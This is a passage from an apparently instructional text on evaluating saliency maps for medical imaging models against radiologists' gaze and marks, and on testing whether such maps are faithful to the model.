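A score of 1 means that the eyes landed, on average, on places one standard deviation brighter than the rest of the map.

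AUC, applied to gaze, is the chance that a place the reader looked at is brighter on the saliency map than a place picked at random. It depends only on how places rank by brightness. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) point out in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that a faint glow over the rest of the image therefore lowers a map's score very little, which means a blurry map can score well.

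KL divergence, by contrast, grows without limit as the saliency map approaches zero in a place where the reader looked. Bylinskii and colleagues showed this by blanking a random quarter of the brighter pixels in perfect maps. The correlation fell from 1 to 0.85, which seems fair, but the KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform grey image. Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises such misses less severely and can't exceed 0.69.

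Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by their combined area. It depends on a threshold that turns each map into a region, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. In the four-patch example, keeping only the brightest patch of each map gives an IoU of 0 between the model and gaze, keeping the brightest two gives 1, and keeping the brightest three gives 0.5.

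The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the brightest point of the saliency map lies inside the marked object. This makes it easy to compare very different kinds of maps, but only the peak counts, so a map that peaks on a nodule scores a hit even if it is nearly as bright over the shoulder.

Here are the results for the example, with average gaze scored as if it were another model. For the pointing game, we assume that an expert marked patch 1.

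| Score against gaze | Model | Second reader | Average gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| NSS | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.029 |
| Jensen–Shannon (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| IoU, brightest patch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, two brightest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU, three brightest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
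| Pointing game | miss | hit | miss |

The scores also disagree on real data. Lee and colleagues varied how far before a spoken finding their time window began. The peak of the gaze map fell inside the expert mark most often with a two-second window, while IoU kept rising up to three seconds, the longest they tried. The differences were small, but the best window depended on which score was used.

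No single map is best under every score. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converted the output of models that predict where people look in photographs into probability distributions, then derived from each distribution the map expected to do best on each score. Maps from different models tuned to the same score looked more alike than maps from one model tuned to different scores. Tuning made the models' rankings much more consistent across scores, though some disagreement remained. A Grad-CAM map isn't tuned to any of these scores because it isn't a prediction of gaze. Its sharpness and contrast come from the network's grid and the software that draws the map, and they can raise or lower its score even if the network's behavior stays the same.

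### Centre bias

The last column of the results is worrying because average gaze, which uses no information about the image, ties with the second reader on three scores and does better on both divergences.

This also happens with real people. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple maps against the gaze of 39 people looking at 300 photographs. One map was a blob in the middle of the picture, and another was a single viewer's gaze, scored against everyone else's.

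| Map | Correlation | NSS | AUC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Uniform grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

On AUC, the blob scores nearly as well as one person's gaze map. On KL, the person's map scores far worse than a plain grey one, because it is blank in many places where other people looked. People tend to look near the middle of a picture, partly because photographers put the subject there. This centre bias should be stronger on chest X-rays, since every image has the same organs in roughly the same places. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* reports correlations between radiologists' gaze paths of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, on 41 X-rays that five radiologists each read. Any habit the radiologists share counts as agreement in these figures, including one they would follow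 on any chest X-ray.

The usual remedy is to test whether a saliency map resembles the gaze on this image more than it resembles gaze in general. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used a simple version for correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{shuffled}}(S,G)=\rho(S,G)-\rho(S,B)$$

where $B$ is the average-gaze map. In the four-patch example, the model's map correlates with gaze at 0.6 and with average gaze at 0.8, which leaves −0.2. The second reader's correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, leaving +0.2. The raw scores made the model look a little worse than the reader. The corrected ones reveal that what the model shares with the reader's gaze is mostly what any chest would have produced, whereas the second reader responded to something in this particular image.

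Average gaze scores 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, while a map of random noise scores about zero because it correlates with nothing. The correction therefore goes beyond removing the reward for central brightness and scores it below noise. This penalty is harsh, since a centrally bright map is right about where radiologists usually look.

A similar correction for AUC, called shuffled AUC, compares fixated places with places where people looked on other images, rather than with random places. In the example, the model scores 0.465 and the second reader scores 0.535, where 0.5 is chance.

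Information gain is a third option. It measures how much better the saliency map predicts each fixation than average gaze does, in bits:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 S(f_i)-\log_2 B(f_i)\big]$$

with both maps scaled to sum to 1. The model gets −0.10 bits and the second reader −0.06. By this measure even the second reader, whom the other two corrections favour, is a poorer guide than average gaze. Choosing a correction therefore requires as much care as choosing a score, and someone who tries all three and reports the kindest can make most maps look respectable.

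### Ninety-one chest X-rays and five radiologists

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues applied these corrections to 91 chest X-rays from REFLACX that all five radiologists had read. They scored each radiologist's gaze against the average of the other four to get the reader ceiling. For a lower bound, they used software to outline the lungs and then filled in the space between them, which gave an outline with no information about disease.

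They trained two kinds of network on the same 14 labels: an ordinary CNN and one with attention gates, which are extra layers that scale down parts of the feature maps before the network computes its scores. They then made Grad-CAM maps for both.

| Map | Correlation | Shuffled correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | about 0.51 |
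| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

On raw correlation, the outline of the lungs agreed with radiologists' gaze as well as a radiologist did. Raw correlation alone therefore can't support a claim of agreement, since a very high score could mean only that the map is bright over the chest. The correction also reversed the order of the two networks, as the ordinary one had better raw scores but worse shuffled scores than the one with attention gates.

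The best Grad-CAM map then scored 0.029, against a reader ceiling of 0.028. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after controlling for centre bias, saliency maps "can be as similar" to radiologists' gaze as other radiologists' gaze is. That is correct for this score, but the radiologists themselves barely beat random noise, which would score about zero. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.055, on a scale from −2 to 2. Matching them on this score therefore can't show that a map is expert-level.

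The score subtracts a map's correlation with average gaze from its correlation with radiologists' gaze on the image. A radiologist's map correlates at 0.632 with colleagues' gaze and about 0.604 with average gaze, while the Grad-CAM map correlates at 0.343 and about 0.314. The differences are almost identical, even though the radiologist's map resembles the gaze on the image nearly twice as strongly. A map can therefore reach the ceiling on this score while resembling both references only weakly.

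On shuffled AUC, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.529, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The Grad-CAM score is about halfway between chance (0.5) and the radiologists' score, which serves as the ceiling. This is the better evidence that Grad-CAM picks up something specific to each image, but it is also evidence that Grad-CAM does so less well than a radiologist.

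The ceiling is low partly because many of these X-rays had nothing in particular for the readers to look at. On the 17 normal images, the radiologists' shuffled correlation was −0.056, so each one's gaze was more like average gaze than like their colleagues' gaze on the same image. On the 74 abnormal images it was 0.048, and Grad-CAM's was 0.045. The ceiling is also low because a single reading is a sparse, noisy sample of where someone might look, while average gaze pools hundreds of readings and is smooth. On the photographs, where viewers had more varied things to look at, one viewer's shuffled AUC was 0.64 and the estimated limit for a very large group was 0.81.

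The map that reached the ceiling combined 14 Grad-CAM maps, one for each label. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tried including only the labels the network considered present, weighting every label by its probability, and counting all 14 equally. For the ordinary network, the raw correlations were 0.252, 0.408 and 0.437 respectively. Counting all labels equally worked best for both networks, and they suggest this is because radiologists check for every abnormality, including those that turn out to be absent. This makes sense for matching gaze, but the resulting map mixes in evidence for diagnoses the network rejected, so it doesn't explain any single answer the network gave. It was also the best of eight maps tested on the same 91 images, which slightly inflates its score.

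### Gaze or expert marks

An auditor can check whether a saliency map highlights the disease by comparing it with expert marks instead of gaze. Each mark corresponds to one finding, as a Grad-CAM map does, and marks leave out healthy tissue that the radiologist inspected and cleared. But they record only what the expert concluded, not how the expert searched the image, and a normal X-ray has no marks to compare with.

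A reader's gaze can differ greatly from the regions the same reader marks. In the recordings that Lee and colleagues used, 99.5% of the findings had at least one fixation inside the marked region, yet the gaze map for the whole reading usually peaked outside it. A saliency map that highlighted every lesion perfectly would therefore match such a gaze map poorly.

CheXlocalize, a benchmark from 2022, became the standard example of scoring saliency maps against radiologists' marks. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, and three others outlined them independently to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of seven saliency methods, but its IoU was on average 24% below the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% below. It did worst on lung lesions, which are small, and better on large findings with simple shapes. *MedicalPatchNet*,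 a later study of a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch, uses the same outlines and human benchmark.

Two results from the benchmark show why such scores need careful interpretation. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double the radiologists'. This is probably because the radiologists disagreed about where a hazy area ends, which lowered their IoU, rather than because Grad-CAM locates consolidation better than they do. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks detected the devices almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.969), but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time. An agreement score can't show whether the network or Grad-CAM caused this mismatch, because it doesn't measure whether the map is faithful to the network.

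Comparing a saliency map with marks requires a baseline, just as comparing it with gaze does. Lee and colleagues' anatomical prior landed on the mark about half the time without using the patient's image, so a saliency map that lands on it equally often on those X-rays performs no better than the prior.

The scores in *Is our attention misplaced?*, by Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, show how misleading an agreement score can be without a baseline. The paper compares a CNN and a vision transformer with radiologists' marks on chest X-rays and mammograms, and reports agreement of 88% to 97%. It measures agreement as the share of pixels on which the two maps match, including pixels that are blank in both. If a box covers 5% of an X-ray, a blank saliency map agrees with it on 95% of pixels but has an IoU of zero. If the patient is healthy and there are no boxes, the blank map scores 100%. Judging by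 the paper's accuracy figures, about two thirds of the chest X-rays in its test set were healthy.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the transformer agrees better with radiologists than the CNN does, at 94.7% against 88.1% on chest X-rays. However, they used occlusion to make the CNN's maps and attention weights to make the transformer's. If the attention maps had fewer bright pixels, that alone could produce the gap.

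Another way to get a trustworthy reference is to use synthetic images, in which the exact location of each lesion is known. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, did this with mammograms. One saliency method, Ablation CAM, overlapped the lesions far better than another, Eigen CAM, when both were applied to the same network. Rotating the image or lowering the simulated radiation dose also changed the heatmaps, while the network's accuracy stayed stable. An agreement score can therefore depend on how the technician positioned the patient.

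### Clinical geneticists looking at faces

Many of the same difficulties arise in a study from outside radiology. Clinical geneticists learn to recognise some genetic conditions by their effects on the face. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians as they looked at 16 photographs of faces for seven seconds each. Ten photographs showed people with different genetic conditions and six showed people without one. The team also trained a network to name the condition and used occlusion tests to make its saliency maps.

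Everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth, which is the equivalent of centre bias for faces. To correct for this, Duong and colleagues subtracted each group's average gaze from its maps. They then kept only the strongest parts of the saliency map, so that it covered the same share of the face as the gaze map, about 7%.

| Comparison | IoU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who recognised a condition, and the network | 0.15 | 11.15 |
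| Clinicians and non-clinicians who answered correctly | 0.47 | 2.73 |

They conclude that people and the network examine faces differently, and add that neither way is necessarily superior. An IoU of 0.15 is still above chance, since two regions placed at random, each covering 7% of the face, would have an IoU of about 0.04. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap between the two rows is much less certain.

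The second row compares the averages of two groups of people, and averaging reduces individual differences. A proper reader ceiling would compare one clinician with the others, and would probably be lower than 0.47. The team also subtracted average gaze from the human maps but not from the network's map. If the network relied on the eyes, which would be reasonable for a condition that changes their shape, the measured overlap would be too low.

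The people and the network weren't quite doing the same task, either. The clinicians in the first row had correctly decided that the person had some genetic condition, but many couldn't name it. Eighteen of the 22 named Down syndrome and only four named Williams syndrome. The saliency maps, however, show what raised the probability of the specific condition. The KL figure of 11.15 calls for particular caution because the thresholds set more than 90% of the face to zero on both maps, and KL becomes extreme at zeros.

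The preprint *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions* (Duong, Johny and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the thresholds matter. Before the team matched the areas of the two maps, the IoU between clinicians and the network was 0.11, whether the comparison included all but the faintest gaze or only the most intense. After matching, it was 0.15 and 0.10 respectively. The IoU between the two groups of people stayed at 0.47 and 0.34.

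### What to report with a score

Averaged over all 14 labels on the 91 chest X-rays, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.343 with the gaze of four radiologists, and 0.029 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.055) after subtracting their correlation with average gaze. A fifth radiologist scored 0.632 and 0.028 on the same two measures, an outline of the lungs scored 0.637 and −0.187, and noise would score about zero. Reporting all these figures is more useful than writing that "Grad-CAM matches radiologists' gaze at expert level", which could lead readers to think that the network sees what a radiologist sees.

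The baseline should come from the same kind of image. On chest X-rays, a blob in the middle is too easy to beat because the lungs lie on either side. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues aligned the lungs and heart across images, averaged the gaze, and fitted the average to each patient. For expert marks, the equivalent baseline is a map of where the marked finding usually occurs.

A reader ceiling requires at least two readers per image, so it can't be calculated for the main part of REFLACX or any of EyeGaze. It also depends on the number of readers. Bylinskii and colleagues compared groups of one to 19 viewers and extrapolated to an unlimited number. The correlation was 0.53 for one viewer against the rest and 1.00 at the limit. So a model that reaches a one-reader ceiling has matched the group only as well as one noisy individual does, and it may still be able to improve a lot. Cardiff University's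 dataset has many readers but few X-rays, so it provides a much steadier estimate of where radiologists look but covers a narrower variety of patients.

Agreement can depend on the finding. A model can agree with experts about large hearts but not about small nodules, and an average over both hides this. A report should say which label the saliency map explains, whether the reference is gaze for that finding or for the whole reading, and what happens on images where the finding is absent. It should also give the blur and the threshold. Duong and colleagues halved the default radius of their eye tracker's heatmaps because the default was too imprecise for comparisons, and anyone trying to reproduce their IoU would need to know that.

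Uncertainty is easy to understate when one patient can supply several findings. Lee and colleagues handled this by resampling patients 10,000 times, keeping each patient's findings together. Their interval reflects variation between patients but not between readers. The intervals from the 91 X-rays also leave out variation between readers, because they treat the same five radiologists as fixed. With so few readers, one person with unusual habits could shift both the ceiling and the model's score, and only recording more readers would fix this.

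Lago and colleagues propose a standard card for any explanation feature in a medical device, listing its intended users, task and known failures, and how its developers tested it. Agreement, which they call plausibility, is one of four properties they would measure. The others are whether the explanation stays stable under small changes to the image, whether it reflects the model's internal workings, and whether it helps the person using it.

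## Whether a saliency map shows what the model uses

A developer could lay the same average-gaze map over every chest X-ray and present it as the model's explanation. The map would agree fairly well with radiologists' gaze but contain no information about the model. Saliency methods compute their maps from the model itself, but the areas they highlight don't necessarily affect its output. If a map isn't faithful in this sense, its agreement with gaze isn't evidence that the model uses the areas radiologists look at.

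Suppose the saliency map for the four-patch image from the previous section is now identical to the gaze map, and an occlusion test gives the effects in the last row.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fall in score when hidden | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The map's correlation with gaze is a perfect 1. To compare the map with the occlusion effects, rank the patches by brightness (1, 2, 3, 4) and by effect (3, 4, 2, 1). Spearman's rank correlation turns the differences between the ranks into a score from −1 to 1:

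$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(4+4+1+9)}{4\times 15}=-0.8$$

where $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks and $n$ is the number of patches. The model depends mostly on patch 4, where the radiologist hardly looked. If patch 4 held a hospital's metal token, an auditor who saw only the two maps would approve a model that was reading the token. A mismatch would be no more useful, because with an unfaithful map it could easily be a false alarm.

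Asking people to rate the maps doesn't help, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them would learn to rely on the cross. A faithful map would highlight the cross, but people would give that map a low rating. Nobody knows in advance which parts of a real scan a network depends on, so researchers have to test the maps indirectly.

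### When the map adds up to the score

For one common design, simple algebra settles part of the question. Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which means that the network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions. It then multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\left[\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\right]$$

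Here $z_c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, $b_c$ is the bias, $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(u,v)$, $w_{kc}$ is that feature map's weight for the diagnosis, and the maps have $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The order of addition makes no difference, so we can add over the feature maps first and the positions second:

$$z_c=b_c+\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v),\qquad M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$$

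The score is the average value of the class activation map, $M_c$, plus the bias. For example, if the map has four cells with values 6, 1, −2 and −1, its average is 1, and with a bias of 0.5 the score is 1.5.

Grad-CAM gives almost the same map for these networks. The gradient of the score with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_{kc}/HW$, so Grad-CAM's weights are the network's weights divided by a constant. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight X-rays, where the two calculations differed by less than 0.00002 on maps whose brightest cell was 31.25. They conclude that the map can't independently check the decision, because it only shows how the evidence summed in the score is spread across the image. When such a network wrongly gives pneumonia a high score, its map must be bright somewhere, because a high score requires a high total across the map.

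The algebra covers only the last step, showing how much each cell of a coarse grid added to the score. Earlier layers have already mixed information from a wide area of the X-ray into each cell, so a cell over the lung may be bright partly because of something nearby. Grad-CAM also sets negative cells to zero. In the example, that leaves 6 and 1, which average 1.75 over the four cells and no longer account for the score.

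*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) builds networks that compute the class activation map first and then average it to get the score. For a network with a single final layer, such as the widely used ResNet-50, this only changes the order of the sums, so the ordinary network already had the same map. Computing the map first lets training act on it directly, for instance by pushing its weaker cells towards zero. A ResNet-50 trained in this way to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.979, against 0.988 for the original. The conversion changes networks with several final layers more, and the equivalence doesn't hold for a transformer that doesn't pool its patches. Maps from these networks, and from the earlier layers of any network, need testing.

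### Randomising the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that shows what the network learned should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Make a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
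3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A related test uses a new network trained on shuffled labels. This network could memorise the labels for more than 95% of the training images, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back to the image, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods make sharp, attractive pictures that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness without using a trained model.

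Adebayo and colleagues explained the edges in saliency maps using a tiny network that slides a single three-by-three-pixel filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that link it to neighbouring positions with positive results. Across an even area, the same positions are positive around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of positive results changes and so does the gradient, so the map traces edges even when the filter is random.

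Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black, then multiplies the total by the pixel values. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The signs of the values had become random, but a heatmap that displays only their magnitude does not show this.

A pass shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but not that the bright areas matter most. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on two chest X-ray models, and Grad-CAM passed for both. After they randomised the last layer, the new maps correlated with the originals at 0.030 for the CNN and −0.125 for the vision transformer. For the CNN, the algebra above made a pass almost certain, because the map is a weighted sum and the test replaced its weights. For the transformer, Grad-CAM passed even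 though the share of its saliency that lay over the chest correlated only weakly with the shares from two other methods (0.08 to 0.22).

Failing the test can mislead as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. An untrained network responds to it too, so its map can resemble the correct one through no fault of the saliency method. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to distinguish whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop's maps did change with training, and they highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.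 Chest X-rays are probably closer to the digits than to the paired photographs, since the ribs and heart dominate every image.

### Hiding one patch at a time

The occlusion test measures the effect of each part of the image directly:

$$\delta_p=m(x)-m(x_{\setminus p})$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's score for the original image and $m(x_{\setminus p})$ is its score with patch $p$ hidden. A map passes if its bright patches are the ones with large effects, as measured by a rank correlation. A pass is more informative here than in the randomisation test, because it connects the map to changes in the output.

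But something has to replace the removed patch, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss. A mid-grey square on a dark lung looks roughly like pneumonia, which appears as a pale patch where the lung should be clear, so it might raise the pneumonia score even though it covers healthy tissue. A black square might suggest air. Neither kind of square appears in the training images, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles a real scan.

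The result of an occlusion test also depends on the size of the patch. A small patch may cover only part of an enlarged heart and leave much of the evidence visible, while a large one may cover a nodule along with the rib, the vessel and the metal token beside it. When evidence appears in several places, hiding one of them leaves the others visible, whatever the patch size. In the networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained to recognise race, hiding any one square of the image had little effect, so a reader might conclude from an occlusion test that the networks used none of the squares.

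### Deletion and insertion curves

Hiding patches cumulatively deals with some of this. In a deletion test, the researcher hides the brightest patch on the saliency map, then the next brightest, and so on, recording the model's confidence each time. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. Confidence should then rise early, so the area should be large.

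In the four-patch example, suppose the model starts with a confidence of 0.90 and the patches' effects add up. Deleting patches in the map's order lowers the confidence to 0.85, 0.83, 0.73 and 0.33. Deleting them in order of their true effects, largest first, lowers it to 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33. The area under the confidence curve is 0.76 for the map's order, 0.47 for the true order and 0.62 on average for random orders. A smaller area means a better ranking, so the map that matches the radiologist perfectly ranks the patches' effects on the model worse than a random order does on average.

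Some tests of this kind can't distinguish a good map from a useless one. Average Drop, a popular score, multiplies the image by the saliency map so that only the bright areas stay visible, and gives better scores to maps that preserve the model's confidence. A map bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets the best possible score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map at half brightness everywhere except two pixels. It did about as well as real saliency maps, even on a combined score meant to prevent such tricks.

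They got better results from a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings instead of a flat colour. ROAD deletes pixels in two separate runs, starting once with the most important and once with the least important, and compares the damage. The useless maps scored low. To see which tests could be trusted, Domeniconi and colleagues trained networks to recognise geometric shapes pasted onto busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each picture appeared equally often behind every shape, so only the shape could predict the label. ROAD scores followed the true quality of the maps much more closely than Average Drop, which did worst. That true quality is still partly assumed, since a network could recognise a square from one corner and ignore the rest.

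Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the choice of filling also matters on real breast MRI scans. Their model, a transformer that reads the scan slice by slice, classified each breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans and removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, giving them the lowest brightness in the scan, and attention masking, which blocks them inside the transformer so that they don't affect the calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random order and four of the saliency methods.

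| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random with black patches. The black and white fills were far outside the scans' brightness range, so hiding any patch probably disturbed the model, whether or not the patch mattered. A researcher who used only black patches could easily have concluded that none of these methods worked.

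Poolpol and colleagues write that saliency methods perform much like random masking under fixed fills. This is true of the black fill, but the lowest-brightness fill separated Grad-CAM from random masking almost as well as attention masking did. They also stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill, but the top methods differ only slightly and their confidence intervals overlap, so there is little evidence that the fill changes which method ranks first. Attention masking, which they prefer, works only for transformers and still gives the model an unusual input, a scan with parts missing.

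Poolpol and colleagues also warn that saliency methods differ in what their maps explain. Grad-CAM makes a map for a particular diagnosis, while raw attention weights give the same map whichever diagnosis is in question. To compare them fairly, they averaged Grad-CAM over all three diagnoses. This raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being specific to one diagnosis.

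The maps' appearance did not predict their scores well. On malignant scans, nearly all the methods tied to a diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion scores differed widely. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the methods might rank differently with a more accurate model. The effect of the black fill is less likely to depend on the model's accuracy.

### Planting a shortcut

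Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by creating a shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, check that the network depends on it, and see whether the saliency map highlights it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this with pictures of cats and cars, adding a small white square to the top left corner of every car image in the training set. The network is right on 98% of test images when the cars have the square and 63% when they don't, compared with 83.5% and 86.5% for a network trained without it. On images with the square, Grad-CAM's brightest point falls inside it every time.

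On images without the square, Grad-CAM's brightest point still falls in that corner 92% of the time. The map is right, because the network uses the square's absence as evidence for a cat. An auditor who saw a bright patch over an empty corner of an X-ray could wrongly dismiss the map as faulty.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added more realistic marks to chest X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted block over the lower part of the image. The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and the share of positive training images with a mark ranged from 0% to 100%. Sun and colleagues scored the maps only on images where adding or removing the mark reversed the diagnosis, which confirmed that the network was using it. They then measured how much of the mark lay in the brightest tenth of the map, and whether the map changed when the mark did.

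The two gradient methods tested, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, did poorly. Guided Backprop highlighted the mark to a similar extent whether or not the network depended on it. SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions, did best among the methods for ordinary networks. It found the tag very reliably but did poorly on the lines, probably because a compact tag fits inside one region and a long thin line doesn't. Attri-Net, a network that builds a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on the maps, had the most balanced results.

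A saliency map that highlights a mark doesn't prove that the model uses it, because the map might highlight anything conspicuous. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with faint watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. In training, the watermark predicted the animal for some networks, while for others it was equally common on both animals or never appeared. On the test images, the presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether it had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The study used five saliency methods, but not Grad-CAM.

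This shows that a watermark appearing bright on a saliency map is poor evidence of a learned shortcut, but the maps weren't necessarily unfaithful. The network trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images and 0.871 when half the images had a watermark. The watermark was evidently changing some of its outputs, and a faithful map should show that. Clark and colleagues add that a network may need to process an uninformative watermark to recognize the animal underneath.

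A planted-shortcut test therefore needs a comparison with a network that ignores the mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with X-rays of hands and knees in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They counted a network as dependent if adding the mark switched more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the class paired with the mark, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. They then compared each map with an ideal map showing only the mark, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For a hospital tag on hand X-rays, maps made from plain gradients scored 0.65 on dependent networks. They still scored 0.56 on normal networks, so an auditor would often raise a false alarm.

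The methods also did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape. When the researchers looked only at images without the mark, as an auditor unaware of it would, the maps didn't clearly show that anything was wrong. Passing a test with a tag is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the kind of hospital traces that Zech and colleagues detected across most of an X-ray.

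### Attention maps in medical vision-language models

Most of these tests were developed for image classifiers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied several of them to VLMs that answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. They tested three versions of Google's MedGemma-4B: the original, one with five layers fine-tuned, and one with all 34 fine-tuned. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model; CheXagent, a chest X-ray model; and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. As controls, they used two ordinary classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, and produced their saliency maps with Grad-CAM.

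The images came from several collections. PadChest provided 637 questions with boxes drawn by radiologists, VinDr-CXR provided 300 more questions with boxes, and CheXlocalize provided 643 cases with precise outlines. Another 98 questions on MIMIC-CXR images, each with several rewordings, tested whether a model's answers stayed consistent.

Two of the three main tests measure agreement with expert marks. On PadChest, Sadanandan and Behzadan took the attention from the last text token to each image patch, averaged it over the middle layers and kept the top tenth. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes, compared with 0.042 for the same boxes shifted to one side and 0.052 for boxes placed at random far away. The model's attention was slightly less likely to fall on the finding than on the comparison areas.

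None of the four ways of making maps from the VLMs put more than 22% of a map's brightness inside the CheXlocalize outlines. Both classifiers' maps did significantly better than shuffled maps on every measure. But the contrast between the classifiers and the VLMs is weaker than the paper suggests. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had 20.9% of their brightness inside the outlines, slightly less than the 21.4% for the best MedGemma version. On a measure of how well a map ranks pixels inside the outline above those outside, the DenseNet's maps scored 0.074 higher than shuffled maps, and maps from one of the fine-tuned MedGemmas scored 0.107 higher.

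Only the occlusion test bears on faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, filled one square at a time with mid-grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. This took 256 runs per question, except for Qwen3-VL, where they used an 8 × 8 grid to save memory. The table shows the rank correlation between attention and these effects on PadChest, and the share of each that fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

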